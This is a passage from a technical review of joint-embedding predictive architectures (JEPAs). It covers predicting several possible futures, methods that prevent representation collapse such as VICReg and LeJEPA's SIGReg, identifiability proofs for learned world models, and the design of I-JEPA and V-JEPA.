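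The capacity argument holds up better than the blur argument. A video generator that samples the ball going left also has to produce one particular arrangement of leaves, which is useless to a planner comparing hundreds of possible actions. This makes generative models inefficient for planning, but that is a much weaker criticism than LeCun's statement that token-based ones "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative world models can already replace some functions of traditional simulators in specific scenarios, though objects still appear or vanish without cause and shapes drift over long sequences.

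### JEPAs that predict several futures

JEPAs can also average over possible futures, as in LeCun's example of the fork in the road. LeCun proposed the latent variable z as a solution, but *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) notes that existing JEPA planners still made a single prediction. Huang's variational JEPA (VJEPA, distinct from Meta's video model V-JEPA) predicts a probability distribution over future representations.

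If that distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a fixed variance σ², the loss for a prediction ŝ when the true representation is s is:

−log p(s) = ‖s − ŝ‖²/(2σ²) + constant

An ordinary JEPA minimises squared error, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ². If σ² can vary, the planner has a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. But a Gaussian has one peak, so to cover two possible outcomes, such as left and right, it has to spread over the space between them.

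Huang's later model, described in *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), predicts a weighted mixture of K Gaussians:

p(s) = π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(μ_K, Σ_K)

Each Gaussian N can represent one possible future. Its mean μ gives the predicted representation, its covariance Σ gives the uncertainty around that prediction, and its weight π gives the probability of that future.

Huang tested the mixture on a simulated robot that may pass either side of an obstacle, depending on something it cannot observe. When the planner used only the average of the predicted paths, the robot collided 55.6% of the time, because an action can look safe on average when one of its two possible paths hits the obstacle. When the planner used the full mixture from the same trained model, the collision rate fell to 0.25%. A planner with a single Gaussian also avoided collisions, but its routes were about 25% longer because it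 steered around the whole area of uncertainty. In a simpler test, the mixture had no advantage when the two futures were nearly the same.

*Branch-JEPA* (Song et al., 2026) takes a similar approach, predicting several weighted representations and never averaging them. Its model kept 10.3% more effectively distinct futures than the baseline model. In Huang's navigation test, a simplified version of this method found both routes but did not model the uncertainty around each one, and it collided 6% of the time.

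Huang's navigation test uses the robot's state directly instead of training an encoder on images, so it shows how considering both futures helps a planner, but not whether an encoder would keep the information needed to tell them apart. Gögl and Yau address that problem by training Var-JEPA to reconstruct its observations as well as predict representations. Reconstruction encourages the encoder to keep the ball's direction, but it also means the model must account for the leaves again.

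## What stops the model from learning a useless constant representation?

A model that has to reconstruct its input must keep information about it. JEPA training has no such requirement, because the model computes both the prediction and the target. In its barest form the loss is:

L = ‖Pred(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

Here f is the encoder for both parts of the data, x and y. Suppose the encoder outputs a list of zeros for every input, and the predictor turns zeros into zeros. The loss is then zero, its minimum, even though a cup on a table and a cup in pieces on the floor have the same representation. Training can also move gradually towards this solution. If the predictor only multiplies its input by a matrix, halving every representation cuts the loss to a quarter without the model learning anything.

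*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls it **complete collapse** when the encoder gives every input the same representation. In **dimensional collapse**, the representations still vary, but in fewer dimensions than the space has. For example, an encoder with two outputs might always give both the same value, so every representation lies on a line and the second output adds nothing. Dimensional collapse is harder to notice because different inputs still get different representations.

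### Contrastive methods

Contrastive training prevents collapse with negatives, or wrong answers. Suppose each prediction has 256 candidates, the true target and 255 negatives from other images. If sₖ is the similarity between the prediction and candidate k, a common loss is:

L = −log( exp(s_true) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

A constant encoder makes all 256 candidates equally similar to the prediction, so the true one gets a probability of 1/256. The loss is then about 5.5, far from zero, so training moves the encoder away from collapse.

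LeCun objected in his 2022 paper that the number of negatives may have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because each negative pushes representations apart only where it lies. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) add in *VISReg* that negatives introduce sampling bias, since a supposed wrong answer may show the same kind of object as the right one, and that searching for difficult negatives takes extra computation.

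### Target encoders and stop-gradient

I-JEPA and V-JEPA use two copies of the encoder. The ordinary encoder processes the visible part of an image or video, and the predictor works from its output. The target encoder supplies the representations that the predictor has to match. After each training step, the target encoder's parameters θ̄ move slightly towards the ordinary encoder's parameters θ:

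θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

If m is 0.996, the target encoder closes 0.4% of the gap between it and the ordinary encoder at each step. It would need about 173 steps to close half the gap if the ordinary encoder did not change.

Training also applies a **stop-gradient** to the target, so the software treats the target as a fixed number when it updates the parameters. Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and the target is 1. With the stop-gradient, training only raises the prediction. Without it, training would also lower the target, and over many examples the representations would grow more alike.

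The I-JEPA paper, *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), found the moving average essential for training Vision Transformers (ViTs), networks that process an image as a grid of patches. But nobody has fully explained why the combination works. The constant solution still has zero loss, so something about how training proceeds must keep the encoders from reaching it. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods have no analytical guarantee against collapse.

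The moving target also makes training harder to monitor. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the training loss of recent JEPAs may not fall steadily, and it correlates poorly with performance on later tasks.

Another way to prevent collapse is to freeze an encoder that has already been trained, as the robot version of V-JEPA 2 does, but then the encoder can't adapt to the robot's data.

### Variance and covariance penalties

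VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2022, writes the protection against collapse into the loss. It takes a batch of N examples and two altered copies, or views, of each. The encoder turns the views into two sets of representations, Z and Z′, with d numbers per representation. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out the three terms:

Invariance: s = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²

Variance: v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))

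Covariance: c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

The invariance term pulls the two views of an example together. The variance term penalises any of the d numbers whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1 (ε is a tiny constant that keeps the square root stable). The covariance term penalises pairs of numbers that rise and fall together, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of numbers i and j. The full loss is a weighted sum of these terms, and the variance and covariance terms apply to Z and Z′ separately. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) uses weights of 25 for variance and 1 for covariance.

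VICReg gives a constant encoder a variance penalty of about 1, the maximum. It also penalizes representations that lie on the line from the earlier example. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the variance penalty is zero, but the covariance penalty is 1.

VICReg's variance and covariance penalties can miss more complicated relationships between coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate follows a standard bell curve and the second equals either the first or its negative, with equal chance. The points all lie on two lines that form an X, but both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, so neither penalty applies. VICReg also needs a covariance matrix with d² entries for d dimensions, or about 17 million entries for 4,096 dimensions.

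### Why LeJEPA aims for a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun instead begin by asking which distribution of representations is best when the later tasks are unknown. They conclude that it is the isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-curve shape in every direction.

Part of the argument concerns linear probes fitted by least squares. The total variance of a probe's coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/vₖ, where vₖ is the variance of the representations along direction k. This sum is 2 for a round two-dimensional cloud of representations with variances of 1 and 1, but about 10.5 for a stretched cloud with the same total variance, split into 1.9 and 0.1. Probes trained on different samples from the stretched cloud would therefore disagree far more. If the probe also penalizes large coefficients, the stretched cloud gives a more biased result on at least one task.

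That argument requires equal variances but not a bell curve. The case for the bell curve comes from probes that predict by averaging nearby examples. Their predictions are biased where the density of examples changes sharply, because more of the neighbours come from the denser side. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under some regularity assumptions, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises the main part of this bias for a given total variance.

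### Testing the cloud one direction at a time

The training penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), measures how far a batch of representations is from an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Testing this directly in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if and only if their projections onto every direction are identical.

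At each training step, the software draws random directions, 1,024 by default. It projects all N representations onto each direction a, which gives single numbers uₙ = a·zₙ, and compares these with a standard Gaussian using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·uₙ)

EP = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

φ̂ is the batch's characteristic function, which describes a distribution by its frequencies, much as a spectrum describes a sound. The characteristic function of a standard Gaussian is exp(−t²/2). The weight w(t), also exp(−t²/2), keeps the integral finite, and 17 values of t between −5 and 5 are enough to approximate the integral. SIGReg is the average of EP over all the directions.

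Balestriero and LeCun considered simpler tests than the Epps–Pulley statistic. A finite number of moments, such as the mean, variance and skewness, doesn't uniquely determine a distribution, and higher moments give unstable gradients. Tests that sort the values are hard to split across many processors. The Epps–Pulley statistic needs only averages, and its gradients are bounded.

Now take 256 two-dimensional representations that lie on a line, such as (0.8, 0.8) and (−1.3, −1.3), where the shared value follows a standard Gaussian. The formula gives these average scores:

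| Direction | Projected values | Average EP |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, (1, 0) | Standard Gaussian | 1.1 |
| Along the line, (1, 1)/√2 | Gaussian with variance 2 | 17 |
| Across the line, (1, −1)/√2 | All zero | 105 |

A true isotropic Gaussian has an average score of 1.1 in every direction because of random variation in the batch. The line passes the test only in the horizontal and vertical directions, and a random direction almost never matches either exactly. The test also detects the X that VICReg misses. When the points are projected onto the direction perpendicular to one arm of the X, half of them land exactly on zero. The variance of all the projected points is still 1, but the average score is about 14.

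### The full loss and its results

LeJEPA adds SIGReg to a prediction loss:

L = (1 − λ)·L_pred + λ·SIGReg

L_pred = (1/V) Σᵥ ‖μ − zᵥ‖²

Each image has V views, by default two large crops and six small ones. Training pushes the representation of every view toward μ, the average representation of the large crops. Gradients flow through both sides, with no stop-gradient or target encoder. There is also no separate predictor, because Balestriero and LeCun think one is justified only when the two sides carry different information, for example when a robot's action comes between them. The weight λ sets the balance between prediction and shape, and they recommend a value of 0.05.

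In linear-probe tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a LeJEPA ViT-H with about 630 million parameters reached 79% accuracy, close to the 79.3% that I-JEPA had reported for the same size. On eight other datasets, a LeJEPA model with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%, against 78.5% for an I-JEPA model twice as large and trained for three times as many passes through the data. An improved version of I-JEPA scored 80.7%. LeJEPA's advantage over I-JEPA is therefore simplicity and efficiency more than accuracy.

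The evidence for stability is broader. About 50 network designs from eight families all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and the loss fell smoothly even for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The training loss also had a rank correlation of about 85% with later accuracy, so researchers can compare models without labelled data. Some settings still matter a lot. With four views per image, accuracy fell from 72% with two large crops to 53% with one. Das and Chaudhari (2026) point out in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the original results on a 100-category subset vary by up to 7.7 points with λ.

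Older methods still outperform LeJEPA on ImageNet. In *λ-JEPA*, Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) compared ViT-B models after 100 passes through the data. LeJEPA scored 69.7%, DINO 73.9% and iBOT 77.0%. DINO and iBOT both use a slowly updated teacher network, the kind of device LeJEPA was meant to make unnecessary.

The computation SIGReg needs grows linearly with the batch size, the number of dimensions and the number of directions. But Wu and colleagues found that the best accuracy requires more directions than dimensions, so on a single processor the computation still grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. Several processors can share the directions. SIGReg also uses a lot of memory. At a batch size of 2,048, Das and Chaudhari measured 34 GB for SIGReg and 0.14 GB for their own replacement.

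### What the projections miss

The line in two dimensions is an easy case. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 representations that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, along with 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions.

A random direction in 64 dimensions mixes all of them, so the missing ones barely affect the projection. If r of d dimensions are in use, with equal variances and the total held fixed, the variance of the projected values itself varies between directions by:

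2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

The test has to distinguish this from random variation in the batch, which is about 2/N, or 0.008 for 256 examples. For the line, with d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives 0.5, which is easy to detect. For 48 of 64 dimensions, it gives 0.010, only slightly above the random variation. Adding directions doesn't help, because neither quantity depends on their number, but a batch of 1,024 was large enough to expose the collapse. The Cramér–Wold guarantee still holds with unlimited data and directions, but real training has neither. Das and Chaudhari found that, throughout training, LeJEPA's representations had far fewer effective dimensions than were available.

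Wu and colleagues point out that SIGReg's gradient fades as the representations shrink towards a single point. If they are all at zero, moving one slightly left or right changes the score by the same amount, so the gradient is zero and can't push them apart. VISReg therefore controls their scale with a separate variance penalty, whose gradient stays strong during collapse, and uses random projections only to control the shape of their distribution.

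The penalty may also act in the wrong place, because many of these methods apply it to the output of a small extra network, the projector, which they discard after training. Demirel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simple example. Suppose the encoder outputs (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1, so its representations lie on a line. A projector that turns this into (X, |X|) bends the line into a V, which spans two dimensions. The projected points then show no sign of collapse, even though the encoder's representations have collapsed. λ-JEPA adds a penalty on the encoder's output that grows without limit as the variance in any direction approaches zero. In the ViT-B comparison it scored 74.2%, 4.5 points above LeJEPA.

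### Does a Gaussian suit real data?

Das and Chaudhari argue that the two parts of LeJEPA's loss work against each other. If an image's representation has length ρ and its views disagree in direction by an amount D, the prediction loss for that image is proportional to ρ²D. Training can therefore reduce the total prediction loss by giving ambiguous images shorter representations. For example, photographs of black-footed ferrets tend to get shorter representations when the animal is partly hidden. But the other part of the loss pushes the representations toward an isotropic Gaussian, in which length and direction are independent.

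They tested this on the 100-category subset by controlling lengths and directions separately. Accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with separate controls plus enforced independence, and 81.0% with separate controls alone. Their final method, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. On full ImageNet, a ViT-L trained with PolarReg scored 78.8%, against 77.0% with VISReg after the same amount of training. These results are good evidence that LeJEPA's target is stricter than it needs to be, at least for photographs.

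Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, proves that the target can make an encoder keep irrelevant detail. The smallest example has two scenes, each appearing at random in one of two ways, such as under different lighting. An encoder that ignored the lighting would output only two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Outputting −1.3 and −0.1 for one scene and 0.1 and 1.3 for the other improves the fit more than it worsens the prediction. The total loss falls from at least 0.418 to below 0.369, and Xu proves that every optimal encoder keeps some information about the lighting.

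This matters because JEPA's main claimed advantage is that it can drop unpredictable detail. But Xu's examples are artificial. In a 512-dimensional version, two of the 513 scenes account for half the data, and the proof guarantees only that irrelevant detail makes up more than 0.015% of the variance. How often the effect matters in practice is unknown.

Data that combines several modalities may need a target other than the isotropic Gaussian. A picture and its caption share content, so their representations should be correlated, and *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) derives a correlated Gaussian target for this case. For gene-expression data, *LeCellModel* (2026) uses the isotropic target as its only protection against collapse, and replacing SIGReg with VICReg made training less stable.

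### Has SIGReg worked at the scale of V-JEPA 2?

Researchers have quickly extended SIGReg beyond photographs, including to robot planning in LeWorldModel. *AV-JEPA* (2026) used it on about two million YouTube clips with sound and found no sign of collapse, citing a rise in the standard deviation of each dimension from about 0.8 to 1.01. That rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse, since points on a line can also have a standard deviation near 1 in every dimension.

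Some researchers have combined SIGReg with the devices it was supposed to replace. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driving model from New York University and AMI Labs, uses SIGReg with a stop-gradient and a frozen encoder. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses it with a stop-gradient and a moving-average target encoder.

The closest test against V-JEPA 2 comes from LeVJEPA, three of whose seven authors list AMI Labs as an affiliation. It applies LeJEPA's loss to video and discards 95% of the patches in each view, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. For a fair comparison, Kuhn and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2 on the same small video collection they used for LeVJEPA. After the same number of passes through the data, LeVJEPA's ViT-L scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet and had used 5.6 times less computation.

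They also compared ViT-B models with equal computation. LeVJEPA led 61.0% to 51.6% on ImageNet but trailed 40.4% to 42.5% on Something-Something-v2, which tests recognition of movements. The second result is worrying because the method is meant to support world models. The cause may be how LeVJEPA uses the penalty and discards patches, because Demirel and colleagues reached 48.3% on the same test by replacing the loss in its training code.

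None of these experiments matches the scale of the original V-JEPA 2, which trained on a million hours of video. LeVJEPA's largest run used a ViT-L and a dataset that Kuhn and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude smaller. They leave open how the method behaves at the model and data sizes of recent large video models.

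## When does such training recover the true state of the world?

An encoder can avoid collapse and still produce a representation that is hard for a robot to use. Suppose a camera films a table where only the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp vary. If the encoder has two outputs, they could follow a perfect isotropic Gaussian distribution and still mix position and brightness so thoroughly that no simple formula recovers either one.

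The study of **identifiability** asks when training rules this out. The true state of the world is a list of N hidden numbers, z. An unknown process g, which includes the lighting and the camera, turns the state into an image, x = g(z). The encoder f turns the image into a representation, so the whole path from state to representation is:

h(z) = f(g(z))

The encoder never receives z. With a Gaussian target, the best possible result is h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A round cloud looks the same from every angle, so every rotation gives the same training loss. If Q turns the cloud by 45 degrees, the two outputs are (cup + lamp)/√2 and (cup − lamp)/√2. Neither is the cup's position, but adding them and dividing by √2 gives it exactly. Because a linear probe can do this, researchers call the property **linear identifiability**.

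*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the first proof that a JEPA can have this property. The proof applies to LeJEPA once SIGReg has made the representations Gaussian.

### The world in the proof

LeJEPA's two views could be nearby video frames, with hidden states z and z′. The proof makes three assumptions about them:

1. **Independence:** each hidden variable varies and changes without regard to the others.
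2. **Stationarity:** the first and second views have the same distribution of states.
3. **Additive noise:** a variable's next value is some function of its current value, plus noise that doesn't depend on that value.

The main theorem also assumes that z follows a standard Gaussian and changes according to this formula:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the views. At ρ = 0.9, a cup one unit to the right of its average position will on average be 0.9 units to the right in the next view, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The overall variance of the position stays at 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.

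This formula is an extra assumption, because a variable that changed sign whenever it was between −1 and 1 would also keep its Gaussian distribution. But Klindt and colleagues show that the formula follows if the state changes continuously with noise of constant strength.

### Why nonlinear distortions lose

If every output has a variance of 1, the prediction loss is 2N minus twice the sum of the outputs' correlations between views. Training therefore looks for the features of z that are easiest to predict from one view to the next. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another:

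| Part | Formula, scaled to a variance of 1 | Correlation between views | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | ρ | 0.9 |
| Quadratic | (z² − 1)/√2 | ρ² | 0.81 |
| Cubic | (z³ − 3z)/√6 | ρ³ | 0.729 |

An output that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic by variance has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. It adds 0.218 to the loss, while a purely linear output adds 0.2. Every other distortion also raises the loss, so the encoder with the lowest loss is linear. Its outputs must also be uncorrelated with one another, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

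This gives the first theorem, that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and an encoder reaches that minimum only if h(z) = Qz. The representations of such an encoder change from view to view by the same formula as the true state. The argument uses only the variances and covariances of the representations, so it applies to VICReg's penalties as well as SIGReg.

The second theorem is a converse, showing that under the three assumptions, if every optimal encoder is linear, the hidden variables must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable feature of a variable always increases with the variable, but along a curve instead of a straight line. An encoder that learned this feature would preserve the order of the cup's positions but distort the distances between them.

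Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so the third theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the excess prediction loss and ε the distance of the representations' covariance matrix from the ideal one. Then some Q satisfies:

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, D is 0.01/0.18 = 0.056 and the bound is about 0.059. The variances of the cup and lamp add up to 2, so the error is at most 3% of that total. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ gives a bound of 0.76, so the guarantee is much weaker when the two views are almost identical. The theorem allows for imperfect training but still assumes the Gaussian world, although Klindt and colleagues cite it as reassurance that their assumptions need not hold exactly.

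By the fourth theorem, if h(z) = Qz and rotating the states doesn't change the planner's costs, the best plan in representation space is also the best plan in the true state space. Distance to a goal meets this condition on costs. A cost that applies only to the lamp doesn't meet it unless someone first finds the lamp's direction in the representation, for instance with a linear probe and some labelled images. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls the condition strong. The theorem also assumes the effects of actions are known, but a robot has to learn them.

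Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. They assumed as axioms the standard results that Lean's library lacks, such as the correlation formula in the table.

### What the experiments found

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear probe recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 hidden variables. At 4,096 variables, recovery fell to 66% because the batch of 256 examples was too small, and increasing the batch to 1,024 restored it to 99.9%. These simulations tested the training objective under favourable conditions, because the encoder's architecture mirrored the process that generated the data. VICReg did equally well up to 2,048 variables. When the team varied the shape of the hidden distribution, recovery peaked at the Gaussian, as the second theorem predicts. SIGReg worked better with heavy-tailed distributions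 than VICReg did.

A simulated arm with two joints was a harder test because the encoder received only 64-by-64-pixel images. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian formula with ρ of 0.9 or more, a linear probe recovered 95% of their variance. The next test used recordings of the arm controlled by a trained policy. With frames eight steps apart, the best spacing overall, the probe recovered 80% of the variance for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist. With adjacent frames, it recovered 71% for the shoulder and almost nothing for the wrist.

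The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases, so the movements in the data made the difference. But the recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian states. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. That would be awkward for a company that hopes to learn from factories, because machines there move to carry out specific tasks.

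They also tested a limited form of planning with the arm. They drew a straight line between the representations of a start image and a goal image, then looked up the stored images whose representations were nearest to the line. With the Gaussian encoder, the corresponding joint movements were about as direct as the ideal path. This shows that the encoder preserved the geometry, but the test involved no choice of actions and no learned predictor.

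Nobody knows the hidden variables behind real photographs, so the team used ImageNet-X, a set of labels for properties such as pose, colour and background. Across nine properties, linear probes on LeJEPA averaged 67.7% accuracy, against 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO after the same training. Guessing would score 50%. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had far more training data, scored 65.6% and 64.5%. The comparison reduced each model's representation to 64 numbers, which discarded proportionally more from DINO and iBOT than from LeJEPA. LeJEPA scored only 60.5% on pose and 59.4% on background, so this is weak evidence that it recovers the state of a real scene.

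### How far does the guarantee reach?

Many real states break the assumptions. A cup in a gripper moves with the gripper, so their positions are dependent. A joint has a limited range and a cup is either intact or broken, so neither variable is Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables that matter for a task often sum many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. They acknowledge that this is an argument, not evidence. It also doesn't apply to whether a cup is broken. They leave dependent variables as an open question.

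The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose the correlation between views is 0.99 for the lamp and 0.9 for the cup. The quadratic feature of the lamp then has a correlation of 0.98, so an encoder with two outputs does better by describing the lamp twice and leaving out the cup. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in their experiments. It resembles the earlier failure in which JEPAs encoded a fixed background and ignored a moving dot.

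This limits what the theorem can show about JEPA's main claimed advantage, the ability to drop unpredictable detail. In the theorem, every hidden variable is equally predictable and the encoder has exactly one output for each, so the encoder has no less predictable detail to drop. With too few outputs, it loses variables whether or not they matter. In a simulation with eight hidden variables, four outputs captured 49% of their variance.

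### Recovering individual variables

A rotation can cause problems even when it loses no information. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If each learned variable mixes the two positions, changing one variable moves both objects. No test of the distribution can detect this mixing, because rotating the Gaussian leaves it unchanged.

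DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization) instead uses which parts of the image each variable affects. Suppose the cup affects three pixels and the knife affects two others. The separate variables have 3 + 2 = 5 effects on pixels, while two mixed variables have 5 + 5 = 10, because each affects all five pixels. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest effects. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each true variable, up to its order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel out. The sets may overlap. For example, a lamp that affects all five pixels and a cup that affects three have 8 effects when separate and 10 when mixed.

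The method works on a trained encoder. It estimates the effects by fitting small linear regressions from representations to pixels at many points, then minimises the sum of the effects' absolute sizes, which is easier than minimising the number of nonzero effects. In tests on rendered scenes, it separated the variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on all six tests of practical use, including image editing, control and the detection of surprising events.

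Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried DSReg on a physical robot, and their proof depends on LeJEPA's linear result holding. Movable objects may also violate the condition on pixels. If the cup and the knife can each reach every part of the picture, each can affect every pixel, so their sets of pixels are identical. The practical version might still separate them because it measures effects locally, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

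### Adding actions

A robot also needs to know what its actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that training a predictor with actions as an input doesn't guarantee that it learns their effects. For example, if a robot pushed right every time the cup was on the left, the model could predict the cup's movement from its position alone.

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) use actions to help recover the state. For d hidden variables, their proof requires at least 2d + 1 actions (11 for five variables) that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. Training then recovers each variable separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling. The variables needn't be Gaussian, and each can depend on the previous values of others. But every image has to determine the state completely, which excludes velocities and objects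 hidden from view, since a single frame doesn't reveal them.

Liu and colleagues' model, A-JEPA, predicts a mean and a variance for each variable, both of which depend on the action, and uses negative examples to keep the representation informative. They matched each learned variable with a true one and measured the average correlation. In simulations, the correlation rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell as low as 0.53 when they hid part of the observations.

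The same measure shows why accurate decoding isn't enough. In one control environment, a nonlinear decoder recovered 98.9% of the variance of the true state from PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model. Yet the average correlation between matched variables was only 0.485, so PLDM had kept the information but mixed the variables together.

Liu and colleagues also trained A-JEPA on recordings of three types of robot and tested it on two others. After 20 predicted steps, its predictions still explained more than 90% of the variance in the later representations, while those of the PLDM and LeWorldModel baselines deteriorated much more. This is promising for transfer between robots, but the test measured only how well each model predicted its own representations, and the researchers did not use the models to control robots.

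Kaplowitz and colleagues stay closer to the original Gaussian setting and extend it to a finite set of joint actions by several agents. Once the encoder is optimal and fixed, enough new data is sufficient to determine the correct distribution of next states for every action in that data. Their proof assumes that the actions don't depend on the state, but a useful robot chooses its actions based on what its camera records.

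### From prediction errors to bad plans

Even a model that learns the right variables makes some prediction errors. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, calculate how much these can harm a plan. They define regret as the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible actions, minus the probability with the actions the planner chose. For a plan of T steps, they prove:

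regret ≤ 2Tc√R

R is the model's error on the training objective for the action with the largest error, and c depends on how common the start and goal states are. If c = 1 and R = 0.0001, the bound on regret is 0.2 for ten steps. For fifty steps it is 1, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. Halving the bound requires cutting R to a quarter.

The theory also describes a trade-off in the size of the representation. Even with unlimited data, a representation with k dimensions leaves an error equal to the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns it omits, where the patterns are those linking current and future observations. If the strengths are 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, two dimensions leave an error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and three leave 0.01. But a larger representation needs more training data to reach its minimum error. Cui and colleagues treat pixel prediction as the extreme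 case, in which the model omits nothing and needs the most data.

Cui and colleagues prevent collapse with a term borrowed from contrastive learning, so their bound doesn't directly cover models trained with SIGReg. Their result for several steps also assumes that each combination of observation and action has only one possible outcome. They defend this assumption by arguing that physical systems are deterministic. But a camera frame leaves out much of the physical state, and LeCun proposed JEPA because future frames are unpredictable.

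## What have the image and video models learned?

Nobody can list the hidden variables of a YouTube video, so researchers test large JEPAs indirectly, by training probes on a frozen encoder's representations to identify objects, recognise movements or predict someone's next action.

### I-JEPA and the hidden parts of a photograph

In 2023 I-JEPA set the pattern for Meta's later models. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* describes these steps for each training image:

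1. Software cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. The target encoder processes the whole image and produces a representation for every patch.
3. The software picks four rectangles at random, called **target blocks**. Each covers 15% to 20% of the image, or about 38 to 51 patches. The representations of these patches are the correct answers.
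4. The software picks a **context block** covering 85% to 100% of the image and removes any patch that is also in a target block. About a quarter of the image's patches remain, and the ordinary encoder processes only these.
5. For each missing patch, the predictor receives a token made of a learned vector, the same for every patch, plus a code for the patch's position. From these tokens and the context, it predicts the missing representations, one target block at a time.

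The position codes tell the predictor whether it should describe, say, the dog's head or the grass behind it. The loss is the squared error, added up over each block and averaged over the four blocks:

L = (1/4) Σᵢ Σ_{j in Bᵢ} ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖²

Here Bᵢ is the set of patches in target block i, sⱼ is the target representation of patch j, and ŝⱼ is the prediction.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the target encoder processes the whole image before the software cuts out the blocks, so the target for a patch of brown fur can reflect that the fur belongs to a dog's ear. Block size also matters. In a test with labels for only 1% of ImageNet, a small I-JEPA reached 54.2% accuracy with four large target blocks but 17.6% with randomly scattered patches, probably because scattered patches are too easy to fill in by continuing the texture around them.

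I-JEPA was also quick to train. Its ViT-H took less than 72 hours on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), and the paper reports that training was more than ten times as efficient as for a masked autoencoder (MAE) of the same size. Each step took about 7% longer than for the MAE, because the target encoder adds work, but I-JEPA needed only about a fifth as many steps. Together, those two figures make it a little under five times as efficient, so they explain only part of the claim. I-JEPA scored 79.3% on the ImageNet linear probe, compared with 77.2% for the MAE.

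When the researchers replaced the target representations with pixels, accuracy in the test with 1% of the labels fell from 66.9% to 40.7%. They also trained a separate image generator to turn I-JEPA's predictions into pictures. For a hidden part of a bird, the shape and pose of its back stayed the same across the pictures, but the fine detail and background varied. This is what LeCun's argument predicts, but it has a drawback. The MAE counted objects in a scene more accurately than I-JEPA (90.5% against 86.7%), although the two tied at estimating distance.

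### What V-JEPA changed for video

If a patch of video is hidden in only one frame, a model could usually fill it in by copying from the next. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, prevented this by hiding the same regions for the whole clip. Their model, V-JEPA, takes 16 frames, about three seconds of video, and cuts them into 1,568 patches that each span two frames. The masking hides about 90% of the patches on average, which leaves the encoder with roughly 157.

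V-JEPA also minimises absolute error instead of squared error because this made training more stable. The best single prediction is then the median of the possible outcomes rather than their mean.

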